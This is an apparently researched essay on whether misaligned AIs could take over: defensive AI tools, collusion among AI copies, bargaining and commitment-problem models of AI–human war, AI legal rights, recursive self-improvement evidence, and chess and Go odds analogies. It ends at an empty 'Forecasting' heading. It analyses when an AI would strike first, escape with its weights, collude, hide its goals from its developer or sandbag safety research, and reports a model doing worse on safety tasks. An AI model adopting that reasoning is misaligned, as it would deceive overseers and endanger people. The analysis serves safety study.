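Buterin says that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. A disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to fifteen others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and die out.

He doesn't claim that people would win easily, but he thinks a good chance of even partial failure would discourage an attack by an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find the flaws in a program before they released it. He thinks people facing an extremely persuasive AI should have a slightly less intelligent one on their side, on their own devices, to analyse what the persuasive one tells them.

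Buterin recognises that these defences would work only if the attacking AI does not control all the local authorities that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not have so much influence over public debate that nobody wants to build defences.

Kokotajlo asks who would build the defensive tools. In the future he describes, the most advanced AIs share the same misaligned goals, and their company has absorbed its competitors or driven them out of business. If people asked those AIs for protection, the AIs could provide many impressive devices but leave out the ones that would stop a takeover. Another commenter added that even hundreds of competing companies might not be enough, because their similar training methods and data might give all their AIs similar faults.

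Tom Davidson, also in the comments, suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. Its developers could ask it for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for the same. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo thought that people would disagree too much about which ideas were best for an omission to prove anything. Davidson's test might still catch crude sabotage, but it could not reveal that an AI was withholding a defence no human expert had thought of. The more superhuman the AI was, the more such defences there might be.

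Yudkowsky asked why, before AI-caused psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. People often fail to build defences that are within their reach. Buterin accepts that some of his proposals may be unrealistic on a short timetable, but he replies that the scenario assumes technology is advancing extremely fast, so it should also assume that people can build things quickly.

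Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that people would have more room to develop defences if powerful AI took longer to arrive. But he distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat a huge robot army that Consensus-1 had built with the factories of the United States and China.

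Buterin's argument also requires the second-strongest AI to be fairly close behind the strongest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead gets larger. Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, one six months behind the other. If their abilities double every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead eventually makes it 64 times as capable. A tool that was adequate under slow growth could therefore become useless under fast growth, even if it fell no further behind in time.

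### Tools and agents in 2026

The difference between a tool and an agent is less clear in 2026 than it was when Karnofsky compared Google Maps with an autonomous system. Models can now do software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. A person sets the goal and judges the result, as with a tool, but the model chooses its own steps, as an agent does.

Barak and Edelman's distinction fits these systems better, because they always counted self-driving cars and automated traders as short-term AI. A model that spends a whole day fixing a program and has no aims beyond that belongs on the human side of their contest, so the popularity of such models is not evidence for Hypothesis 2. It does count against a possibility Grace described in 2022, that most demand would be for systems like GPT and DALL-E that simply turn an input into an output. By April 2026 she thought agents would probably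 control most of the new AI thinking.

Longer tasks also make it harder for people to judge the results. Someone who receives ten thousand lines of code can run tests, but the code can pass them all and still contain a deliberate security hole. People can ask other AIs to inspect the code, but their ability to keep pace then depends on having at least some capable AIs that will report what the others have done.

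## The case that rivals, laws and bargains would restrain AIs

People may be able to get AIs to report on one another even if none of those AIs cares about people. An employee who dislikes the company may still report a theft to earn a reward or to hurt a rival. Some writers expect misaligned AIs to keep the peace for similar reasons. An AI that could gain from a fight might gain more by avoiding one, because it could lose, other AIs are watching it, and people could offer it a deal.

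### What a takeover would have to be worth

Grace thinks that taking over the universe is a poor way to pursue almost any human goal, because it is extremely hard and would take enormous resources. Control of everything would help her find good romance, for example, but she doubts that takeover is the best way to get it. An AI would probably find takeover easier than she would, but she questions whether it would be so much easier that a laughable plan becomes the obvious best one. If not, superintelligent AIs might spend their time trying to increase Amazon's market share. People would buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it was too much, but the AIs would never see killing all the customers as a good way to sell more.

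Her point can be made more exact. If a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, it should attack only when

chance of winning > what it can achieve peacefully ÷ what it could achieve in control

If an AI can get 80% of what it wants through ordinary work, trying to take over is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. AIs with modest or short-term goals would often face a similarly high threshold. But if an AI wants as much of something as possible, and ordinary work would bring it only a millionth of what it could have by controlling the world, any chance above one in a million is enough. Grace's argument therefore applies to some misaligned AIs but not others, and nobody knows which kind training will tend to produce.

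People also affect how much an AI can achieve peacefully. A company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will probably retrain or delete it. An AI that expects this has little to lose by attacking, so it might attack even if its goals are modest and its chance of winning is low.

### Corporations and soldiers

Grace says that anyone who thinks AIs are more dangerous than corporations, which people have mostly kept under control, should state the relevant difference as part of the argument. Jenner and Treutlein reply that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each has a fairly small number of people, who only partly share the same aims and lose a lot to poor coordination. They say AIs could grow much further.

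This seems right, and it also suggests that most corporations obey the law because governments and rival firms are together far stronger than any one of them. Corporations have behaved differently when they faced weaker opposition. The English East India Company, for example, had its own army and came to rule much of India. The comparison is therefore reassuring only while the rest of society is stronger than any group of AIs that might act together.

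The size of that group would depend on trust. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's reply compared AIs to soldiers, none of whom can rule alone, however good their weapons. The closest a soldier can come is to lead a military coup, which requires winning over a significant part of the army. Most soldiers would rather serve their country. Those who are tempted have to wonder whether a leader who is breaking his promises to the state will keep his promises to them. The commenter thinks this is why many coups fail or don't lead to a stable dictatorship.

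### When AIs could trust one another

Collusion means AI systems secretly cooperating against the people who run them. Colluding AIs would have to find one another, communicate without anyone noticing, and believe that the others would act when the time came. Any of them could also reveal the plot. If fifty AIs each had an independent 5% chance of informing, the plot would stay secret only about 8% of the time.

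Copies of one model might not decide independently. If all fifty would make the same choice, the plot would stay secret 95% of the time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that millions of copies with identical goals should count as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. In that case, the comparison with a coup breaks down, because the copies wouldn't need to persuade each other to join.

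Copies might still disagree if each wants to keep itself running, rather than sharing a goal such as discovering as many prime numbers as possible. Their similarity could also help the defenders, because if people found a situation in which one copy would inform on the others, they could expect the other copies to inform in that situation too.

AIs that were not copies of one another might gradually learn to act together. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes at companies that employ AI workers. They might then pool money for research that benefited all of them, vote on joint decisions, and eventually pay for their own police. He adds that they could fight without a government, since a guerrilla campaign takes much less coordination than a war between states.

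Goldstein suggests making this harder by using many kinds of AI that think in very different ways. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, who studied the strategy of conflict. A mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets, and could easily overpower him, but will fail if its members can't coordinate. But people want AIs to work well together, since many jobs need several of them. The commenter who made the comparison with soldiers said it was unclear whether more cooperative AIs would make the situation better or worse.

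### The price of war

Even an AI with reliable allies might prefer a deal. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that "under very broad conditions" there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting. War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise share. Goldstein applies this argument to AI and humanity.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability 0.6. Fighting would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.1 and humanity's by 0.2, whoever won.

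- The AI expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war.
- People expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from a war.

Any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 is therefore better than war for both sides. The AI has good reason not to fight, even though it would probably win. The range of possible deals is 0.3 wide, which equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

The two sides might fight anyway if they disagreed about who would win. With these costs, no deal can satisfy both once the AI rates its chances more than 0.3 higher than people do. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely because there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. People might assume that AIs will always be docile and put their chance of beating them at 1. Each side would also have a reason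 to bluff. Goldstein recommends war games and better tests of the abilities that would matter in a war.

He also thinks such a war would be harder to limit. Armies sometimes spare the enemy's cities because they have cities of their own to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so neither side would have an obvious place to stop.

### A promise that a growing AI cannot make

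Now suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will later rise to 0.95. The AI will then expect 0.85 from a war and accept no less in a deal. That leaves people with at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 they expect from fighting now. They would do better to attack immediately, even though they would probably lose.

Both sides would regret this war. If the AI kept a promise never to take more than 0.7, it would get 0.7 instead of 0.5, and people would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. But nothing would hold the AI to its promise once it was stronger. This is called a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argues that it can cause wars even when neither side is hiding anything. Goldstein's example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to attack before it grew stronger might strike first.

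The example so far counts only what each side ends up with in the long run, but people would also benefit from peace while it lasted. Suppose a fraction w of all the value in dispute comes before the AI grows stronger, and the AI lets people have all of it. Peace then gives people

w + 0.15 × (1 − w)

This is more than 0.2 once w is above about 6%. The AI would accept such a deal because it would still get about 0.8 overall. A slow rise in the AI's power therefore leaves time to compensate people for what they will lose later. If the rise took only a few weeks, there would be almost nothing to compensate them with.

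Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often avoid war when power shifts smoothly. But he worries that AI will improve in jumps, because new abilities can appear suddenly as models get larger and AIs may start to improve themselves. In the discussion of Jenner and Treutlein's reply, one of the two likewise thought it very unlikely that AIs would keep working within human society after a very fast rise. A commenter agreed but doubted that the rise would take less than six months, and worried more that society might adapt too slowly even with years of warning.

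Some disputes are especially hard to settle because the settlement shifts power between the two sides. An AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off switch and stronger if it gets permission to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even limited permission would shift some power to the AI. He would cap the growth of AI capabilities instead.

### Legal rights for AIs

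Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards war. A company owns its AI and can delete it, and the state will help if the AI resists. A misaligned AI that wants to survive therefore has to worry about the government as well as the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
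| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. People would have a reason to take that right away later, so the AI could not rely on it.

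One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. A contract promising not to start a war would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a takeover. But courts could enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In a model of the proposal, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

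This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later trades are worth less, the two sides would generally just need to make more of them. But if the value falls by more than 0.06% with each trade, even an endless series adds up to less than 5,000. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year with daily trades, but only about 0.7% with monthly ones. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year would discount the future much more steeply than that. The proposal therefore needs very frequent or valuable trades, and AIs that feel safe enough to wait for them.

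Even with the new rights, a side that expected an attack would do best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This gives the general idea some support, but neither side in that conflict was rapidly gaining power relative to the other.

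People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI that was short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. If it was short of electricity, however, people would be using power it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then want to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

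The proposal also gives up some of the protection that Grace describes. She thinks AIs that own nothing and cannot vote may struggle to gain power, while Salib and Goldstein would let them become rich. They reply that whether an AI could win matters less than whether it would gain more by winning than by continuing to trade. They would also deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and could make an AI's property rights depend on its not building up the means to harm people. These restrictions provide much of the proposal's safety because they would slow the rise in the AI's chance of winning, but someone would have to enforce them against AIs that were getting steadily richer.

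None of this would restrain an AI strong enough to win while losing almost nothing. A commenter on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thought that, for ants trying to survive, working out how to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the problem. Goldstein agrees that bargaining models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, and he limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. In the example, as the AI's chance of winning approaches 1 and what it would lose by fighting approaches 0, the smallest share it will accept approaches 100%.

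### Losing control without a fight

People could also avoid war and still lose control. Suppose that in the bargaining example, both sides make a new deal instead of fighting each time the AI gets stronger. By the time the AI's chance of winning a war reaches 0.95, people have at most 0.15 of what was in dispute.

Christiano describes another peaceful route in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to make people much better at achieving what they can measure, which is not always what they want. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any, or an investor might get richer on paper while losing real control over the money. Either Jenner or Treutlein pointed to this scenario in the same discussion. People might officially own the whole economy and notice no AI breaking the law, yet find it harder and harder to get what they want from the economy.

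The commenter replied that people already deal with companies and governments that can outwit them, and are still much better off than in the Stone Age. The answer was that pursuing an imperfect measure may do good up to a point and then start to do harm, though nobody in the exchange could say where that point was.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide. Governments and companies have had to serve people reasonably well because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue and army from AIs would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation, and might give less weight to what they wanted. This could happen without any AI planning or wanting it.

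The citizens would have lost influence, but not yet control, if they could still vote to undo the changes and have the vote carried out. Rival AIs might help people stop one that rebelled, but competition could also make the changes hard to undo, because rival countries would put pressure on any government that tried to give decisions back to slower human officials. Giving AIs legal rights would not solve this problem either, since AIs could use those rights to buy much of the economy through voluntary trades.

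## How far ahead of everyone else's tools one AI could get

Rival AIs, and people with AI tools, can hold back a misaligned AI only if they are not too far behind it. Buterin's answer to *AI 2027* depends on the second-strongest AI being close to the strongest. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which one AI improves itself until no other AI or army could stop it. If one system could get that far ahead, good tools and fair bargains would not help people much.

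### The gaps between developers

Leads among publicly available models have been short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. It also estimates that open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months.

The AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports similarly close scores on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model gave the better answer. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The ratings work like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap between first and fourth means voters would prefer the first model only about 53% of the time. They would prefer DeepSeek's model, at 1,424, to the leader about 39% of the time. But the best closed model's lead over the best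 open-weight one had grown to 3.3%, from 0.5% in August 2024.

Votes like these are weak evidence about how a fight would go, because a voter comparing two answers to an everyday question learns little about which model is better at finding security holes. Epoch AI's figures are more useful, but they measure leads in time rather than how much more the stronger AI can do, which is what matters in a fight.

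### What a few months are worth

As Buterin noted, a small lead gets larger when growth speeds up. For a follower on the same path as the leader,

gap in ability = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

Here are the two leads that Epoch AI estimated, at four different rates of progress:

| Ability doubles every | Leader is seven weeks ahead | Leader is four months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.1 times as capable | 1.3 times |
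| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 3 times | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | 11 times | about 400 times |

Four months is roughly how long METR's time horizons have recently taken to double. At that rate, the leader can do tasks about a third longer than a rival seven weeks behind, which does not sound like enough to take over the world. If progress became eight times faster, the same seven weeks would be worth a great deal, and people defending themselves with open-weight models might have no chance. (Being able to do tasks twice as long does not make an AI twice as likely to win, so the table gives only a rough idea of the danger.)

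The gap between the leading developer and a follower could shrink or grow. The follower may narrow it by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers and paying to use its models for research. But if the leader's AI speeds up its research and the leader keeps that AI to itself, the gap may widen. A developer that made two years of progress each year, while its rivals continued at the old pace, would add a year to its lead every year.

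### AI that improves AI

The usual reason to expect a sudden, enormous lead is that AI can help build better AI, which can then help build the next one even faster. People call this recursive self-improvement, but a note by two METR researchers (2026) cites some writers who apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research and others who reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help.

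Grace objects that a feedback loop can run at any speed. Technology already helps people improve technology, and this has not caused an explosion. Anyone confident that the loop will end in disaster needs evidence that it is fast. She also doubts the argument that, because human brains differ only slightly from those of other apes, an AI slightly more intelligent than humans would be unimaginably capable. The slight difference may have helped people mainly by letting them communicate. Even if it was a breakthrough in thinking, AI researchers might find the equivalent at a quite different stage of AI development.

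How fast the loop can run depends partly on how long each cycle takes. The philosopher Ord calls this the generation time, and argues that capabilities cannot shoot up towards infinity unless it rapidly approaches zero. It is still nowhere near zero, since even a very busy developer takes weeks over each model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Slower loops could still change the world quickly. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors. That would still give rivals and governments far more time to respond than if it happened within weeks.

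### How strong the loop is

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this and disagree, because useful ideas may get harder to find, or researchers may run short of something else, such as computing power for experiments. The paper examines when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more staff or computing.

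They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last.

1. Researchers who use the new model get more done, though nobody has measured well how much more.
2. Their extra work makes training more efficient, so the same computing produces a better model. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
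3. Gaining another point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency.

Each point therefore leads to another full point if it makes research about 15% more productive. If it adds less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless people put in more resources.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is well below 15%, and the researchers think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

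Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate that the staff were really working about 1.55 times as fast. Putting that number into the same formula gives less than 3% per point, under a fifth of what a self-sustaining loop needs. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

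A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% a point, each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on, totaling 2.5 times the original. A developer could progress more than twice as fast without any runaway, as long as people kept supplying the original improvements. These estimates also average over more than a year, and the loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

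The gains may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot helping with the harvest, because many observers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this idea on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a late, heavily optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000, and they made only small further improvements. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code at Anthropic faster than people can review it, which makes human review the bottleneck.

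### The evidence from inside Anthropic

Most public figures on how much AI helps AI research come from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic says Claude writes over 80% of the code added to the company's software. It also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude leads. In September the company said it had not found a sustained twofold speed-up in its progress.

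Two months later, outside researchers did find one, or something close to it. During an eleven-week visit to Anthropic, METR examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their rate before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

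This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a large effect, but it has several weaknesses. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Staff using the newest internal model said it made them up to twelve times as fast, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

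The assessment still weakens one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument can still be made from released models alone, but fails once unreleased ones are included. METR's central estimate also fits poorly with Naam's view of the loop's strength. If each improvement led to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, progress would speed up by 11 to 25%. That would match METR's lowest estimate, but for the speed to double, each improvement would have to lead to another about half as large, which is about half the strength the loop needs to sustain itself. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this.

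Forecasters have drawn more alarming conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. thezvi himself puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both forecasts depend on the loop becoming much stronger than anyone has yet measured.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

The short leads between developers are measured between released models, but developers have better models that they haven't released. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's staff use new models for practical work before outsiders get them. The software developer Willison (2026) saw a sign of this in a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on AI, which rose for the typical researcher from around $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that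 spending rose because staff had gained access to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic may keep its models internal for longer. In July it finished training one of the three models that METR described, and it had still not released that model when the assessment came out on 5 November, more than three months later. That is about twice as long as the median leader stays in front. If an internal model is three months ahead of anything released, and open-weight models are four months behind that, people relying on open-weight models are seven months behind the strongest AI. If capability doubles every four months, the strongest AI would be 3.4 times as capable as theirs, and if it doubles every month, 128 times as capable.

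Even after a model is released, outsiders may not get its full abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI gave only a small group access to its full cybersecurity abilities and gave the public a version that refuses advanced requests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and is the first model OpenAI has released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

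This caution is reasonable, since criminals could use the same abilities. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. But caution about release widens the gap between developers and everyone else unless it also slows the developers' own work. Secrecy about methods may well reduce the danger from a race, but it also makes it harder for a second developer to keep up with the first. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly because the details could help others go faster.

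In the months before a new model is released, only a few companies have the best tools, and a power company or a hospital has to defend itself with older ones. This matters less if the misaligned AI has already been released, because its developer, and probably some rivals, will have something stronger to use against it.

### When the best tool is the misaligned AI

A developer is in a much worse position if the misaligned AI is its own newest internal model, because the developer's best tool is then also its opponent. The developer could ask the model to look for signs of a plot, but would have little reason to believe the answer. The lead that matters in this case is that of the strongest AI over the strongest AI that people have good reason to trust. That lead could be large even if every company had equally capable models.

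A developer could use the previous model to guard against the new one. If the previous model is three months older and abilities double every four months, the new model is about 1.7 times as capable, and the guard may cope because spotting a suspicious action is often easier than planning one. If abilities double every two weeks, the new model is about 90 times as capable. The guard also has to be trustworthy. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when researchers described them as safety research, meeting about 10% of the hidden marking criteria instead of 16%. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic, but whatever the reason, a model that covertly underperforms on safety work is a poor guard.

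Another company's model would be a more independent guard, and a fairly good one usually exists because the gaps between developers are short. But companies that hide their methods from each other may not want a competitor's AI reading their internal messages.

The loop gives a misaligned AI a reason to stay with its developer. If it escaped with a copy of its weights, it would lose the computing power, staff and data used to build better models. It could copy itself onto rented machines, but training a successor would take far more hardware, which would be hard to hide. Meanwhile, other developers would keep improving their models, and at the recent pace some of those models would surpass it within months. If it stayed and hid its goals, it could help build its successors and try to influence their goals, as Karnofsky fears. This would preserve its lead, but it would have to keep deceiving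 the people best placed to catch it.

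## How far superhuman skill carries in games, forecasting and persuasion

An AI could be months ahead of every rival in ability and still enter a struggle for control with far fewer resources than the people opposing it. Most claims about whether skill can make up for that disadvantage are guesses, but people have measured how far it can in a few fields, most directly in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the fact that Stockfish would beat any human from an even start, and chess players have also tried uneven starts.

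### Chess with a piece missing

In a chess game at odds, the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. Players commonly value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Between two strong human players, an extra knight is usually enough to win.

An extra knight used to be enough for a grandmaster to beat a computer too. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the program Komodo, which started without a knight. He lost the first and won the other five. A later version, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten against grandmasters. Then the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, trained a version especially for knight odds. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version beat the grandmaster Aleksandr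 Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses.

Leela has since given strong players even larger handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of Leela's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. The table counts a win as one point and a draw as half.

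| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time for each player | Leela's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakamura | a knight | a few minutes | 14 out of 16 |
| Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Nakamura | its queen | a minute or so | half the points |
| Strong players, mostly international masters | its queen, for a knight | about 3 minutes | over 86% in the first 300 games |
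| Lenderman | a knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15 out of 18 |
| Awonder Liang | a knight | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Joel Benjamin | a knight | an hour, plus 30 seconds a move | 3 out of the first 7 |

People do much better when they have more time to think. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Liang lost six and drew four of his three-minute games, but won one and drew three of the others. Benjamin was rated about 200 points below Liang, yet he led 4–3 in slow games with one left to play, according to a post quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), so he at least tied the match.

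Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) explains how a good player can lose to Leela despite starting with an extra rook. Leela keeps the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooks something. One serious mistake makes the game close, and Leela then usually wins through the opponent's smaller mistakes. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as graded by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. An AI trying to take over might also keep its opponents busy and wait for them to make mistakes. But a government, unlike a chess player, can ask for advice and can often correct a mistake once someone notices it.

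The handicaps are also smaller than they sound. Without a knight, Leela has 36 points of material against 39, or 92% of its opponent's total. Without its queen, it has 77%. These percentages understate the disadvantage, because a missing piece matters more as other pieces leave the board. If both sides lose another 30 points in the game without the knight, Leela has 6 left against 9. But an AI that escaped to a few rented servers would start with far less than 77% of humanity's resources. Some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, since a player with only a king can never win. The matches show that a large advantage in skill can make up for a modest disadvantage in resources, especially when the opponent has little time.

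### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Weaker players can also beat a superhuman program by finding out what it does badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs at the board game Go. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

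Human experts could learn the attack and use it to beat superhuman Go programs consistently without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never played. Developers trained KataGo to resist it, but the underlying weakness remained.

This is encouraging because people fighting a superhuman AI may not need to match its general ability. But Wang and colleagues could train their attackers against KataGo itself. People would find it much harder to practise against an AI that had escaped, or one that behaved differently when it suspected a test. The AI's developer would be best placed to look for such weaknesses, and would have to do so before the conflict began.

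The same result is a problem for anyone who relies on AI guards, because a misaligned AI could search the guards for blind spots that their developer might not be able to train away. Goldstein recommends using many kinds of AI to make collusion harder. But the attack on KataGo suggests that AIs from different developers can share a weakness, so varied guards might all miss the same thing.

### How games can mislead

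Games make AI look stronger than it would be in a takeover. Leela's developers could train it for the exact handicap it would face, but no AI can practice taking over the world. Nakamura also had to play alone and under a time limit, and he couldn't shut the computer down.

Games can also make AI look weaker than it is, because their rules forbid many of the routes to power that people worry about. A chess engine such as Leela can't bribe anyone or conceal that a game is being played. Nor can it spend years as a trusted adviser while others voluntarily hand it resources, which is roughly what Karnofsky expects a patient AI to do.

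Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison for another reason. They think chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at. Most real tasks don't need superhuman speed, and when one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and control the rest themselves. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

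### A prediction that can fail

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor applied this view to two skills that would matter in a takeover. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

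Their reason is that both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning many unavoidable mistakes because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI should stop improving at about the level of the best people, however quickly it gets there.

They recognised that the prediction was imprecise and weren't sure how much to allow for well-known human failings, such as poor calibration (being too sure or not sure enough) in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* describes both halves of the prediction as already false or soon to be. But forecasting and persuasion have turned out rather differently from each other.

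### Forecasting

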